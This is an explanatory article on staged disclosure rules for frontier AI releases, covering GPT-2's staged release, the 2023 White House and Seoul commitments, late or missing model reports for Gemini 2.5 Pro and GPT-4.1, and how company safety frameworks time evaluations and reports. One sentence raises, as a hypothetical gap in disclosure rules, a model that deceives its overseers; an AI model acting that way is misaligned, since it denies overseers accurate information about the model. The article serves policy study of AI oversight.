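# Staged disclosure requirements for frontier AI model releases

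## What a release consists of, and what staged disclosure means

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable of its time. Staged disclosure is a rule or practice under which the developer of such a model gives specified information to specified recipients at set points in the model's life. A developer might notify a government agency when training begins, give test results to a regulator before launch, and publish a report on launch day. The event or date that makes a disclosure due is its trigger. Between 2023 and 2026, AI companies promised staged disclosure in voluntary commitments and in their own policies, and legislators in California, the European Union, New York and Illinois wrote versions of it into law. The rules differ considerably, partly because a "release" is a long series of events, and a company or lawmaker can tie disclosure to any of them.

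### From training to withdrawal

A developer first trains a model by running large amounts of data through it on a cluster of specialised chips for weeks or months. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. At this point only staff can use the model, and outsiders may not know it exists. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) reviews how developers had released their systems since 2018 and ranks the methods from fully closed to fully open. At the fully closed end, only a select group within the company knows about the model, even after training has finished.

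Developers often start using a model internally before they finish developing it. Employees use it to write code, produce training data or test other models, and the public learns of this use later, if at all. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's statement that its staff widely used its Mythos model during the later stages of development.

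A few people outside the developer learn about an unreleased model by testing it. Government institutes, specialist firms and academics get access to look for dangerous abilities, often under a confidentiality agreement. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes three levels of access. With black-box access, testers send inputs, read outputs and receive minimal information. Grey-box access provides substantial information, and white-box access provides comprehensive information and access to the model's internals. Black-box access might suit a minor update, and grey-box access a release with a significant jump in ability.

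In a limited preview, selected customers or partners use the model for real work. The public may know its name and some of its test scores but cannot try it. General release then opens it to anyone who signs up or pays, usually through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other people's software send requests to the model on the developer's servers. Some developers also publish the weights, and then anyone with enough hardware can run a copy.

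Once everyone can use the model, the developer may still update it with further training, new tools or altered safeguards. Only the developer knows how much has changed, and users may see nothing more than a new version number. A hosted model is simple to withdraw because the developer can update or decommission every instance with minimal disruption (*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, 2024), whereas published weights stay in circulation. Weights can also leak before the developer plans to publish them. Stability AI meant to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service in 2022 before publishing the weights, but Solaiman recounts that they leaked after 12 days.

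In practice, launches skip and overlap steps, and writers use the terms loosely. Deployment usually means making a model available to people outside the developer, but some writers also count internal use. California's statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts only availability to third parties and excludes access that is mainly for developing or evaluating the model.

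### The documents

Developers report what they know in a few standard documents. A system card, or model card, describes one model's abilities, testing, risks and safeguards. OpenAI published an early one with its language model GPT-2 in 2019. A safety framework, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, is a company's standing policy on severe risks across all its models. It typically sets out which test results require stronger protections.

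California and New York require developers to publish a transparency report on a model by the time they deploy it. The report includes items such as the model's release date and intended uses, and in California a system card that contains the required items is enough. Companies that have signed the EU Code of Practice send the European AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report (Model Report). It must describe, among other things, how the developer uses the model to build, oversee or evaluate models, a requirement that Charnock and colleagues quote.

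Several of these duties depend on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, which lawmakers treat as a rough proxy for capability. US state laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. A cluster that sustains 10^19 operations a second would take about 116 days to reach that number.

### GPT-2 and the meaning of "staged release"

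In a staged release, the developer opens access to a model in steps, while in staged disclosure it shares information about the model in steps. Either can happen without the other. A company can admit partners, then customers, then everyone, and publish nothing about the model's risks until the end. It can also brief a regulator in three instalments and open the model to everybody on a single day. OpenAI staged both access and disclosure for GPT-2.

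OpenAI announced GPT-2, which could write coherent paragraphs, in February 2019. It had built four versions and immediately published the weights of the smallest, which had 124 million parameters (individual weights). The 355 million version followed in May, the 774 million version in August and the full 1.5 billion version in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's own account, attributes the delay to the risk of fake news, impersonation in email and automated abuse on social media. Larger versions tended to write more reliably, so the company could study a smaller one in public use before releasing the next.

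OpenAI shared information about the models before it released them all. In May it published sample outputs from all four versions, including the two it was still withholding, so that researchers could train software to detect machine-written text. Four research organisations studied the full model while the public had only smaller ones. OpenAI wrote in August that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version, might change its plan for the last step.

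The evidence was mixed. Cornell researchers asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text, and the average score out of 10 rose from 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version to 6.72 for the next size up and 6.91 for the largest. The small final increase made OpenAI more willing to publish the largest version. The Middlebury Institute showed that extremist groups could fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen texts) to write propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, but the company had said in August that a working system would likely need to be at least 99.9% accurate. OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse and released the weights.

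It is hard to judge how much the nine months achieved. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and by November other developers had released larger models. OpenAI still kept to its plan, to give the field a test case of a complete staged release. Its monitoring of public forums could not rule out quiet use by states or sophisticated criminals. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) recommends audits during a staged release and suggests that a neutral third party decide who gets early access, because auditors who depend on the developer for access may fear losing it if they publish unflattering results.

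At each stage of GPT-2's release, OpenAI published the weights of a separate, larger model. Discussion has since moved to models that developers offer only through an API, and "staged release" now covers almost any cautious start. A forum post titled *Staged release* lists three current meanings: releasing a weaker version first, releasing to a small number of users first, or releasing the model with functions such as fine-tuning switched off. In *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the term means giving access to a widening set of people, with auditors and expert testers ahead of the public. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* treats widening access separately from offering an API first and the weights later. An interviewee in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) wanted developers to release research papers first, then an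 API, then the weights. Stages also have no standard length, although Solaiman thinks serious research on social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years. A company could give twenty customers a two-day head start and call it a staged release, and no agreed definition would rule that out.

According to the forum post, staging probably matters little when each model is only slightly better than the last, provided that the developer tests well and guards against misuse. The post makes an exception for models close to having dangerous abilities. This exception has become relevant because Anthropic, as Charnock and colleagues note, disclosed a significant leap in Mythos's cyber capabilities before releasing the model.

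### Turning a promise into a rule

Promises about information are vague in the same way. Any developer might sign the sentence "We will be transparent about our models," but nobody outside the company could show that it had broken this promise. A checkable promise has to specify which product it covers, what triggers the duty to disclose, what information goes to whom, and what conditions require an update.

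"Our models" could mean every experiment or only the flagship product. A compute threshold settles the matter:

> We will be transparent about every general-purpose model that we train with more than 10^26 operations.

This number is convenient because the developer can estimate it before training starts. But outsiders have trouble verifying it, and an efficient model below the threshold may be as capable as one above it.

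The sentence still has no deadline. If the trigger were general release, the company could run a preview for months with nothing due, so a stricter version uses the first outside access:

> We will be transparent about every such model by the day we first give outsiders access to it, other than to test it for us.

A calendar can also serve as the trigger. A report every three months suits internal use, which has no launch day.

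"Transparent" has to go as well, and what replaces it depends on who will read it. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, sort information by recipient. In their scheme details of training go to government alone, while risk assessments, incidents and safeguards go also to independent experts and to other developers, provided that those developers contribute information of their own. A company's promise can divide public from confidential material in a similar way:

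> By that day we will publish the results of our tests of whether the model helps with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and name the outside testers. We will give the full test records to the national AI safety institute.

That leaves updates. Without a rule for them, the report soon describes a model that nobody uses any longer; if every small change called for a new one, the company would do little else. One possible condition is a change in the results:

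> Before we offer a version that we have trained further, we will repeat the tests. If any score has risen by more than five percentage points, we will publish a new report.

Anyone can now compare the date of the report with the date of first access, look for the promised results, and ask the institute whether it received the records. They still have to rely largely on the company's own account of the compute figure and the repeat tests.

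The company could satisfy every clause above and still not disclose a danger that the drafters never listed, such as a model that deceives its overseers. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) describes the trade-off. Specific rules are easier to verify and often cheaper to enforce, but they go out of date and invite box-ticking or gaming, as in Volkswagen's diesel emissions scandal. Broad principles adapt better but are harder to police. Because regulators still understand the risks poorly, the paper recommends starting mostly with principles under close oversight and making them more specific as good practice emerges. It also stresses that the right level of detail differs between requirements. On that reasoning, a deadline and a recipient can be exact from the start, but the list of tests needs to stay flexible.

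### Disclosure before and during training

A trigger on launch day gives a government no time to prepare. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, makes the case for a much earlier one. The paper starts from a promise that sixteen companies made at the AI Seoul Summit in 2024: to assess risks across a model's life, including, as appropriate, before and during training, and to be open about how they did it, with sensitive details going only to trusted recipients such as their home governments. Belfield lists eight things a company could share before a run begins:

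- the expected start and end dates
- the expected compute
- a description of the training data, including any biological sequences
- the expected abilities, and whether they approach a risk threshold
- the plan for monitoring the model during training
- the location, owner, energy source and capacity of the computing cluster
- the physical, personnel and cybersecurity measures
- who will test the model, with what resources and for how long

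Advance notice lets testers keep staff free for the weeks after training ends, and lets cyber agencies, police and schools plan for what the model may do. The items can also be checked against one another. A cluster that sustains 10^19 operations a second completes about 2 × 10^26 operations in eight months. A developer that reported such a cluster, an eight-month run and a total below 10^26 would need to explain the discrepancy. Later, the government can compare the testing the developer promised with the testing it carried out. Expected abilities are only a forecast, and Belfield concedes that training can bring surprises, which is why one item covers monitoring during the run.

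The United States briefly had a rule of this kind. President Biden's 2023 executive order, as Kolt and colleagues describe it, required developers to inform the federal government about training activities, possession of the weights and the results of adversarial testing. It applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained primarily on genetic sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In October 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a different requirement, that firms disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*).

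The main drawback is that disclosure could give sensitive information to competitors and attackers. Training dates suggest when a model will launch, and compute figures suggest how much a company is spending, so a competitor could change its own plans to launch first. Charnock and colleagues also worry about revealing a new training run well before release, and about rivals accelerating if they learn that a company has shifted a lot of compute to internal use. Details of the cluster and how it is protected could help a thief or a saboteur. Belfield considers the paperwork a smaller problem, because companies already have this information by the time they commit to an expensive run.

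These objections apply mostly to publication. Kolt and colleagues propose reporting details of current and upcoming training runs only to government. Belfield proposes that a company state publicly whether its security meets its commitments but describe the measures confidentially. Charnock and colleagues suggest sharing details that might reveal a new run with auditors and regulators first, then with the public after a short delay. Confidential reporting also creates a security risk, because an agency that holds every developer's training plans is an attractive target for spies. Kolt and colleagues list information security first among the things a government recipient needs.

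For most of the eight items, Belfield says that someone must weigh the costs against the benefits but does not weigh them. The argument for sharing information with a government that can keep it secret looks strong. Publishing the dates in advance is harder to justify, because testers and security agencies, who have the most immediate use for early notice, can get it privately. If notice were only private, schools and job centres, which Belfield also has in mind, would have to wait.

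## The 2023 White House commitments and the missing reports of 2025

In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight voluntary commitments to President Biden's administration. They promised to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope" (White House, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, 2023). They did not promise to give advance notice of training runs, which Belfield recommends.

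The commitments covered only generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", which then included GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2. Each report should include the safety evaluations, any limitations that affect how people should use the model, its effects on societal risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Companies could withhold results on dangerous capabilities if publishing them would be irresponsible. The companies intended to keep the commitments until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force.

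### What the wording leaves open

The promise has no due date. A company that publishes its report three weeks or a year after launch has still published a report. Although the companies did not sign anything that specified launch day, one can reasonably argue that it was the intention, because the report should contain the tests the company used to judge whether the model was fit to deploy, and those results ought to exist before deployment.

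A service that anyone can sign up for is clearly "public", and use by the developer's own staff clearly is not. A preview for fifty corporate customers could be considered public or not, and so could a test version open to everybody.

"New" and "significant" are harder still, because developers keep changing models that are already on sale. In 2025 comments on a draft report about AI policy for California, the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, observed that new releases increasingly take the form of frequent small updates. A single update may not justify a system card, but several together can change a model's abilities and risks considerably. CDT suggested that developers also update their reports at regular intervals, even without a major launch.

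Whether a model exceeds the "current industry frontier" can depend on which date "current" refers to. If it means July 2023, the threshold stays at GPT-4, and nearly every later flagship model exceeds it. If it means the day of each release, the threshold rises with every launch, and a company whose models always rank second never has to publish a report.

The administration changed the comparison in September 2023, when eight more companies signed. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) applied to models more powerful than "the current most advanced model produced by the company". This was sensible for firms such as Cohere and Stability AI, which might otherwise have promised nothing. It also means a company with two product lines can keep improving the weaker one without ever having to report on it. Neither document specifies whether the September wording also applies to the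 first seven signatories.

The same vagueness made the commitments hard to score. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Wang, Huang and colleagues, turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and applied them to what 16 signatories (Apple had joined in 2024) had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers scored every item independently and disagreed on about a quarter of them, partly because the wording was ambiguous. The average company scored a little over half, while OpenAI came first with 83.3% and Google third with 76.7%. The paper's main criticism is that nobody created a mechanism to monitor whether companies kept their commitments. Seven of its indicators concern public reporting, but they check only whether a company has reported on a subject such as capabilities or safety evaluations, not when. A company could therefore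 score well even if it reported late, and within months both OpenAI and Google faced complaints about late reports.

### The Seoul commitments

By then both companies had made a similar promise at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, where sixteen organisations, including Google, OpenAI and xAI, agreed to report publicly on their models' capabilities, limitations, and appropriate and inappropriate uses. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text, which defines frontier AI as general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". This includes models that only equal the current best, so the scope is somewhat wider than in the July 2023 commitments.

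The Seoul text also allows more secrecy. Companies should be open with the public about their risk assessments unless this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". They should still share withheld details with trusted recipients and explain what part outsiders play in assessing their models.

Reports on individual models again had no due date. The signatories did promise to publish their safety frameworks by the next summit, in France, a deadline outsiders can check. By December 2025 the number of signatories had grown to twenty, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with a published framework.

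### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 under the label "experimental". In the launch post, *Gemini 2.5*, Google DeepMind's chief technology officer, Kavukcuoglu (2025), called it the company's most intelligent model and claimed that it led common benchmarks by meaningful margins. Developers could use it that day in Google AI Studio, and paying subscribers could select it in the Gemini app. Within a week Google had opened it to all Gemini users, according to Google's *The latest AI news we announced in March*. The label seems to have had more to do with commercial terms than with audience size, since Google had not yet set prices or offered the higher usage limits that customers need for large-scale production.

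Google published no model card with the launch. On 2 April a spokesperson told *Fortune* that the company had tested the model before release and that a report with more safety information was "forthcoming", but a week later there was still no card. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, reported that the release appeared to violate the White House and Seoul commitments and a code of conduct the G7 countries had agreed in October 2023. Google did not answer when they asked whether it had submitted the model to the British or American government testing institutes, although it had given the British institute earlier Gemini models.

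Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) appeared on 16 April, 22 days after the model's launch. It contained benchmark scores, known limitations and a few automated safety results relative to an older model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, but no red-teaming results. Google listed tests for dangerous capabilities among the evaluations it had carried out, but gave no results from them and promised a separate report "coming soon". It would publish one detailed technical report per model family, and the one for the 2.5 series would follow after the series became generally available.

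Kevin Bankston, an adviser at CDT, called the documentation "meager" and saw a race to the bottom on safety and transparency. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) reports that he suspected Google had released the model before finishing its tests. He also considered a more innocent explanation, that Google had finished testing but had adopted a policy of withholding results until the model left preview. A Google spokesperson called any suggestion that the company had reneged on its commitments "inaccurate".

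The missing results mattered because they included an early warning about the model's cyber capabilities. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), as updated on 9 May, contains a long section on dangerous capabilities. Google defines "critical capability levels" at which a model may pose a significant risk of severe harm without extra safeguards, and it sets alert thresholds well below them. Gemini 2.5 Pro had not reached any critical level, but it had reached the alert threshold for one of the cyber levels. The March version solved 75 of 76 easy autonomous hacking challenges, 10 of 13 medium ones and 1 of 13 hard ones. In response, Google planned to test models more often and speed up its work on safeguards. People had been using the model for at least 22 days, and possibly as many as 45, before they could read these results.

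It is still unclear what Google knew on launch day. Neither version of the card gives dates for the dangerous-capability tests. In May Google wrote that its evaluations of the previous model, Gemini 2.0, had given it confidence that 2.5 was unlikely to reach a critical level. That would explain a decision to launch before the new results were ready, but it does not prove that Google made one. In April Google described its evaluations and red teaming as "held prior to release". It dropped those words in May, but that may be ordinary editing.

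Google can defend its timing under the wording of the 2023 promise, which set no deadline. It can hardly argue that the promise did not cover the model, which by Google's own account led the field and which anybody could use within days. The April card's content is also hard to defend, because it omitted the adversarial testing results called for in the White House text. Google later published its dangerous-capability results, which weakens any argument that publishing them would have been irresponsible.

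Google's changing labels make the record difficult to follow. Google launched the model as "Experimental" and called it "Preview" in the April card. In a footnote to the May card, it renamed the same model "Experimental (03-25)" and gave the name "Preview (05-06)" to a newer version. In the April card, Google reported that the model's rate of text policy violations was 3.6 percentage points below that of Gemini 1.5 Pro. In the May card, it reported a difference of 7.0 points for the same model because it had since revised its evaluations. The delay can't be reconstructed from Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page, which shows only the date of the latest update, 27 June 2025.

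### Deep research and GPT-4.1

Earlier in the year, OpenAI launched deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports, and published its system card weeks later. Nolan and Kahn, who note the delay in their article on Google, report no explanation from the company. The case also raises a doubt about the wording of the White House promise, which covers "model" releases. A company could describe such a tool as a new product built on an existing model, even if the ability to search and act for long periods creates risks that the model alone did not have.

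OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 and planned no report for it. The company told the press that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", since OpenAI's reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, beat it on many benchmarks. Reasoning models work through a problem in intermediate steps before they answer.

The factual claim holds up reasonably well. Google's May card includes the scores that OpenAI reported for both kinds of model. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, GPT-4.1 scored 66.3% and o3 scored 83.3%. On SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real software problems, they scored 54.6% and 69.1%. But the result depends on which models are compared. GPT-4.1 scored higher on SWE-bench Verified than o3-mini, an earlier reasoning model that OpenAI had been selling only weeks before, which has a score of 49.3% in Google's April card. Differences in test set-up make such comparisons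 rough, but they show how much the 2023 scope depends on the word "overall".

There is also a decent argument for the exemption. OpenAI published a report on o3 and o4-mini when it released them that same week. If danger rises with general ability, the weaker model is no more dangerous than the stronger ones already covered, and a second report adds little.

Kahn and Nolan reply that OpenAI was advertising GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, an older model whose safety evaluation had found certain risks, all below the level at which the company would have refused to release it. Without a report, nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the improvement had pushed GPT-4.1 over that level. The upper-limit argument also depends on the two models behaving alike and having equally good safeguards. Bankston made a related point about Google's plan for one detailed report per model family, noting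 that versions fine-tuned for uses such as coding or cybersecurity can behave very differently from the base model. On balance, the critics are right about GPT-4.1. A short report with the results of the main dangerous-capability tests would have answered the question, and it would have taken little work, or almost none if OpenAI had already run those tests.

### How the label decided the outcome

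Depending on the comparison, the two models fall under the promises or outside them:

| The model has to beat or match | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The best models of July 2023 | Covered | Very probably covered |
| The best models on release day | Covered, on Google's claims | Not covered, on OpenAI's claims |
| The company's own best model (September 2023 wording) | Covered | Not covered |
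| The most advanced models (Seoul, where a tie is enough) | Covered | Not covered, on OpenAI's claims |

OpenAI signed the July 2023 version, so its exemption for GPT-4.1 depends on reading "current" as of the day of release. This is the more natural reading of the word "frontier", but nobody wrote it down, and OpenAI both applied it and benefits from it. Google labeled Gemini 2.5 Pro a "preview", which left the model in scope but postponed the detailed technical report until general availability, a date that Google would choose.

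In both cases a marketing decision was also a decision about disclosure. Developers have good commercial reasons to call a product experimental, because the label lowers expectations and leaves room for changes. But these reasons have little to do with how many people can use the model or what they can do with it. Transformer's *Google breaks its promises* pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic had recently warned that their models were close to being able to help people build biological weapons. It added that Google was claiming to have a better model while the public had no information about whether it carried the same danger.

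Critics of xAI's reporting on Grok 4 have a narrower basis for complaint. The company never signed the White House commitments, so critics have to rely on the Seoul commitments, which set no deadline and make an exception for sensitive commercial information. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), dated 20 August, includes public transparency among its aims, but it describes thresholds, metrics and procedures that the company "may utilize", which leaves xAI free not to use them.

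Nolan and Kahn quote Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute, who blamed competition and compared the releases to selling a car or a plane and checking its safety later. They also quote Bankston, who argued that if companies could not keep even voluntary promises about transparency, legislators would have to write requirements that companies could not shirk. California did so that autumn, making disclosure due by the day of deployment.

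### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Three disputes in one spring may not be representative, but *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gives a broader picture. It scores 13 companies on a 100-point scale for how much they disclose about their flagship foundation models, which are large models that developers can adapt to many uses. The index began in 2023, and its indicators cover the data and computing power used to build the model, its abilities and risks, and how people use it after release. The researchers asked 23 companies to submit transparency reports. For six of the 13 companies, including Anthropic and xAI, they had to gather the information themselves, using AI agents to help search and checking each result by hand.

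The average score was 40.69, against 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest score in the index's history, while xAI and the image company Midjourney tied for last place with 14. Google's score fell by 6 points from 2024, OpenAI's by 14, Meta's by 29 and Mistral's by 37. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle. The researchers suggest that these companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but have little reason to aim for a good one.

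The fall in the average probably exaggerates the decline in disclosure. Wan and colleagues rewrote many of the indicators for 2025 and scored some companies for the first time, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. A new method had also raised the 2024 average by letting companies disclose new information in the reports they prepared for the index. Some of the decline is real, however. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025, which the changes to the index cannot explain.

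The index found that companies published many risk evaluations but often said little about their methods and gave too few details for outsiders to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions, so a high score might partly reflect memorized answers. Only some let third parties assess a model before deployment, when an outside warning could still delay a launch. The earlier editions also covered how developers decide to release a model and through which channels they distribute it, which is closer to the disputes over Gemini and GPT-4.1. But a yearly score is poorly suited to tracking delays of days, because a late model card can earn the same credit as a punctual one once it is online.

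An index of published documents also cannot detect a test that a company ran but did not disclose, or confirm that a published result is correct. It misses confidential reports to governments, which the Seoul text expressly allows. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that in their own scoring, too, a company may have kept a promise without leaving any public evidence. Scores also depend on the effort a company puts into paperwork, since companies that prepared their own reports for the 2025 index scored considerably higher than those that did not. And because the index assesses flagship models, a company can leave a model like GPT-4.1 without a report and not lower its score.

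## How company safety policies decide when a report is due

The White House and Seoul commitments left the timing of reports to the companies, whose own safety frameworks are the obvious place to set it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each published a framework in 2023 or 2024, and all three have since rewritten theirs. A framework can specify which changes to a model require a new round of tests and which results the company then publishes. The companies have generally written more about when to retest than about what to publish.

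### Counting in effective compute

The first versions of these policies relied on numerical measures, mainly effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for more efficient methods. If a developer learns to reach the same ability with half the operations, each operation counts double. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the example of a developer that uses three times as much compute with methods three times as efficient, for a ninefold increase in effective compute.

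Anthropic's original policy, of September 2023, called for new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and at least every three months. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), published that December, called for them at every twofold increase and after major algorithmic breakthroughs. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, of May 2024, aimed for tests at every sixfold increase and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. The three-month rules covered improvements that need little compute, such as better tools or further training on a small set of examples.

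Suppose a developer has just tested a model trained with 10^25 operations. Its next run will use 3 × 10^25, and its new methods get 1.5 times as much out of each operation. By the end of the run, effective compute will have grown by a factor of 3 × 1.5 = 4.5. The three compute rules would apply at very different moments:

| Policy | Multiple that calls for tests | Operations used when the run reaches it | Share of the run completed |
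| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | 2 | 1.33 × 10^25 | 44% |
| Anthropic, September 2023 | 4 | 2.67 × 10^25 | 89% |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | 6 | Never | – |

The result depends heavily on the estimated efficiency gain of 1.5, which only the developer can estimate. If the true gain is 1.3, the total comes to 3.9 and the run never reaches Anthropic's multiple. The rule was therefore harder to check than it looked, because an outsider would have needed both the compute figure and the internal research behind the efficiency estimate.

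A three-month rule would often have applied before a rule triggered by a fourfold increase in effective compute. If effective compute grows ninefold in a year, a fourfold increase takes about 7.6 months, and by then the three-month rule has come due twice.

Anthropic also wanted its tests to give early warning. If a model passed, reaching the dangerous level was supposed to take at least six times as much effective compute. Anthropic could then scale up by a factor of four before the next tests came due and still have a 1.5-fold margin (6 ÷ 4).

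### Why the companies dropped the numbers

Anthropic loosened its rule first. Version 2.0 of its policy, from October 2024, kept the fourfold multiple but lengthened the testing interval from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led teams to test often rather than test thoroughly and improve their methods. It also dropped the sixfold buffer and the tests specified in advance. Staff instead had to make a positive case, using the best tests available at the time, that a model was far enough from a dangerous level. Anthropic reasoned that fixed tests could miss new risks or indicate danger too early, and that nobody could yet predict how large a buffer should be.

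Anthropic's page of policy updates (2026) lists the lapses the company found when it reviewed the policy's first year. It had finished its latest round of tests three days late. In one domain it had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer, and some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as prompting it to reason step by step. Anthropic judged that these lapses had posed no more than minimal risk to safety. The three-day delay was trivial, but Anthropic could report it only because the rule set a numerical limit.

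Google DeepMind's second version, of February 2025, replaced the multiple and the three-month interval with a plan to regularly test its most powerful models and any that showed an exceptional jump in ability. This version was in force when Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro the following month, and because "regularly" set no deadline, critics had no date to hold the company to. The third version, of September 2025, ties assessments more closely to product releases. Google DeepMind carries out a risk assessment for the first external deployment of a new frontier model, and repeats it for later versions that have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better. The public learns the results mainly from model cards and technical reports, and the Gemini dispute showed that Google had wide discretion over when to publish them.

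OpenAI dropped its twofold rule in April 2025. In the new version, it wrote that advances in reasoning could now produce new capabilities "without as much training as the previous paradigm". This undermines any trigger based on training compute. It also means more frequent launches, so OpenAI wanted automated tests that could keep up.

### OpenAI's four categories

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April 2025, is the most explicit of the three policies about products. It tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cyber, and the ability to speed up AI research. It applies to any new or updated deployment that has a plausible chance of reaching a danger threshold and whose risks an existing safeguards report does not address. OpenAI gives four examples:

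- every frontier model that it plans to deploy externally, such as o1 or o3
- any agentic system (one that carries out tasks of many steps by itself) that substantially extends what frontier AI can do, including significant agents used only inside the company
- any significant change in the conditions under which it deploys an existing model, such as allowing fine-tuning, releasing the weights or adding major features, if the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply
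- incremental updates, and distilled models (usually smaller ones trained to imitate a larger one), with unexpectedly significant gains in ability

A covered model goes through automated tests before deployment. Staff compile the results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders. The group can ask for slower and more expensive work, such as expert red-teaming or laboratory studies. It also decides whether the framework covers a model in doubtful cases.

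The third category is the best improvement on the old rule. When OpenAI lets customers fine-tune a model, it changes what they can do with the model without using any more training compute itself. The second category would plausibly cover a tool like deep research, because it applies to the whole system and not just the underlying model.

The fourth condition for testing is weaker because OpenAI can't know that a distilled model has made unexpected gains until someone has tested it. A footnote also sets a fairly relaxed default. A model distilled or fine-tuned from one below the High threshold, the lower of OpenAI's two danger levels, will ordinarily need no additional safety measures unless there is reason to believe that its abilities have grown significantly. Bankston's warning about fine-tuned versions applies here too.

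The dispute over GPT-4.1 shows how much the list leaves open to interpretation. The framework gives o1 and o3 as examples of a frontier model but sets no threshold, and OpenAI could reply that any improvement over GPT-4o was expected. The general "plausible chance" test might still have covered GPT-4.1, but the Safety Advisory Group would have made that decision.

The duty to publish is vaguer than the duty to assess. OpenAI promises to release its results for "major deployments" but does not define that term or set a due date. The published information should include the scope of the tests, the results in each tracked category and the reasons for deploying the model, though OpenAI may redact or summarise it to protect safety or intellectual property. In the accompanying announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI makes a firmer promise to publish its findings with each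 frontier model release. Under either promise, OpenAI could have to write a new internal report for a changed product without ever publishing one.

OpenAI does not seem to have replaced the four categories since. When it announced on 1 September 2026 that its model Astra had reached Critical, the higher danger level, in cybersecurity, its *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 framework. Yet OpenAI had written in that framework that it expected to update it before any model reached Critical. Two weeks before the announcement, OpenAI had promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to "evolve" the framework to bring its safeguards together across training and deployment.

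OpenAI's practice now goes beyond its written policy. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes three stages: research in isolated environments, use by employees, and external deployment. A model needs a safety review to advance from one stage to the next. The 2025 list mentions internal use only for significant agents, so the checks now begin earlier and cover more. OpenAI also announced on 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. This disclosure was unrelated to a launch, so the promise about major deployments did not require it.

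Legal duties are separate from companies' own safety policies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company complies with the EU Code, and companies have written their own definitions of a "substantially modified" model for California.

### Anthropic's scheduled reports

Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic publishes its main risk analysis in a Risk Report every three to six months. It still publishes system cards with new models. Each Risk Report covers all models publicly available at the time and internal models that pose significant additional risks, including, at a minimum, any that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

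A Risk Report has to explain which threats Anthropic considered, what it knows about each model's abilities and behaviour, what safeguards are in place, how much risk remains and why the benefits justify that risk. Unlike a system card written for launch day, it can also cover events since the previous report. If Anthropic departed from the safeguards described in that report, or started using a risky model internally after it, the new report should discuss this.

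Because AI can change considerably in six months, Anthropic must also produce an analysis between regular reports in two cases. The first is when it publicly deploys a significantly more capable model. The second is when it determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks, in which case it has 30 days from that determination. It can publish either analysis in a system card.

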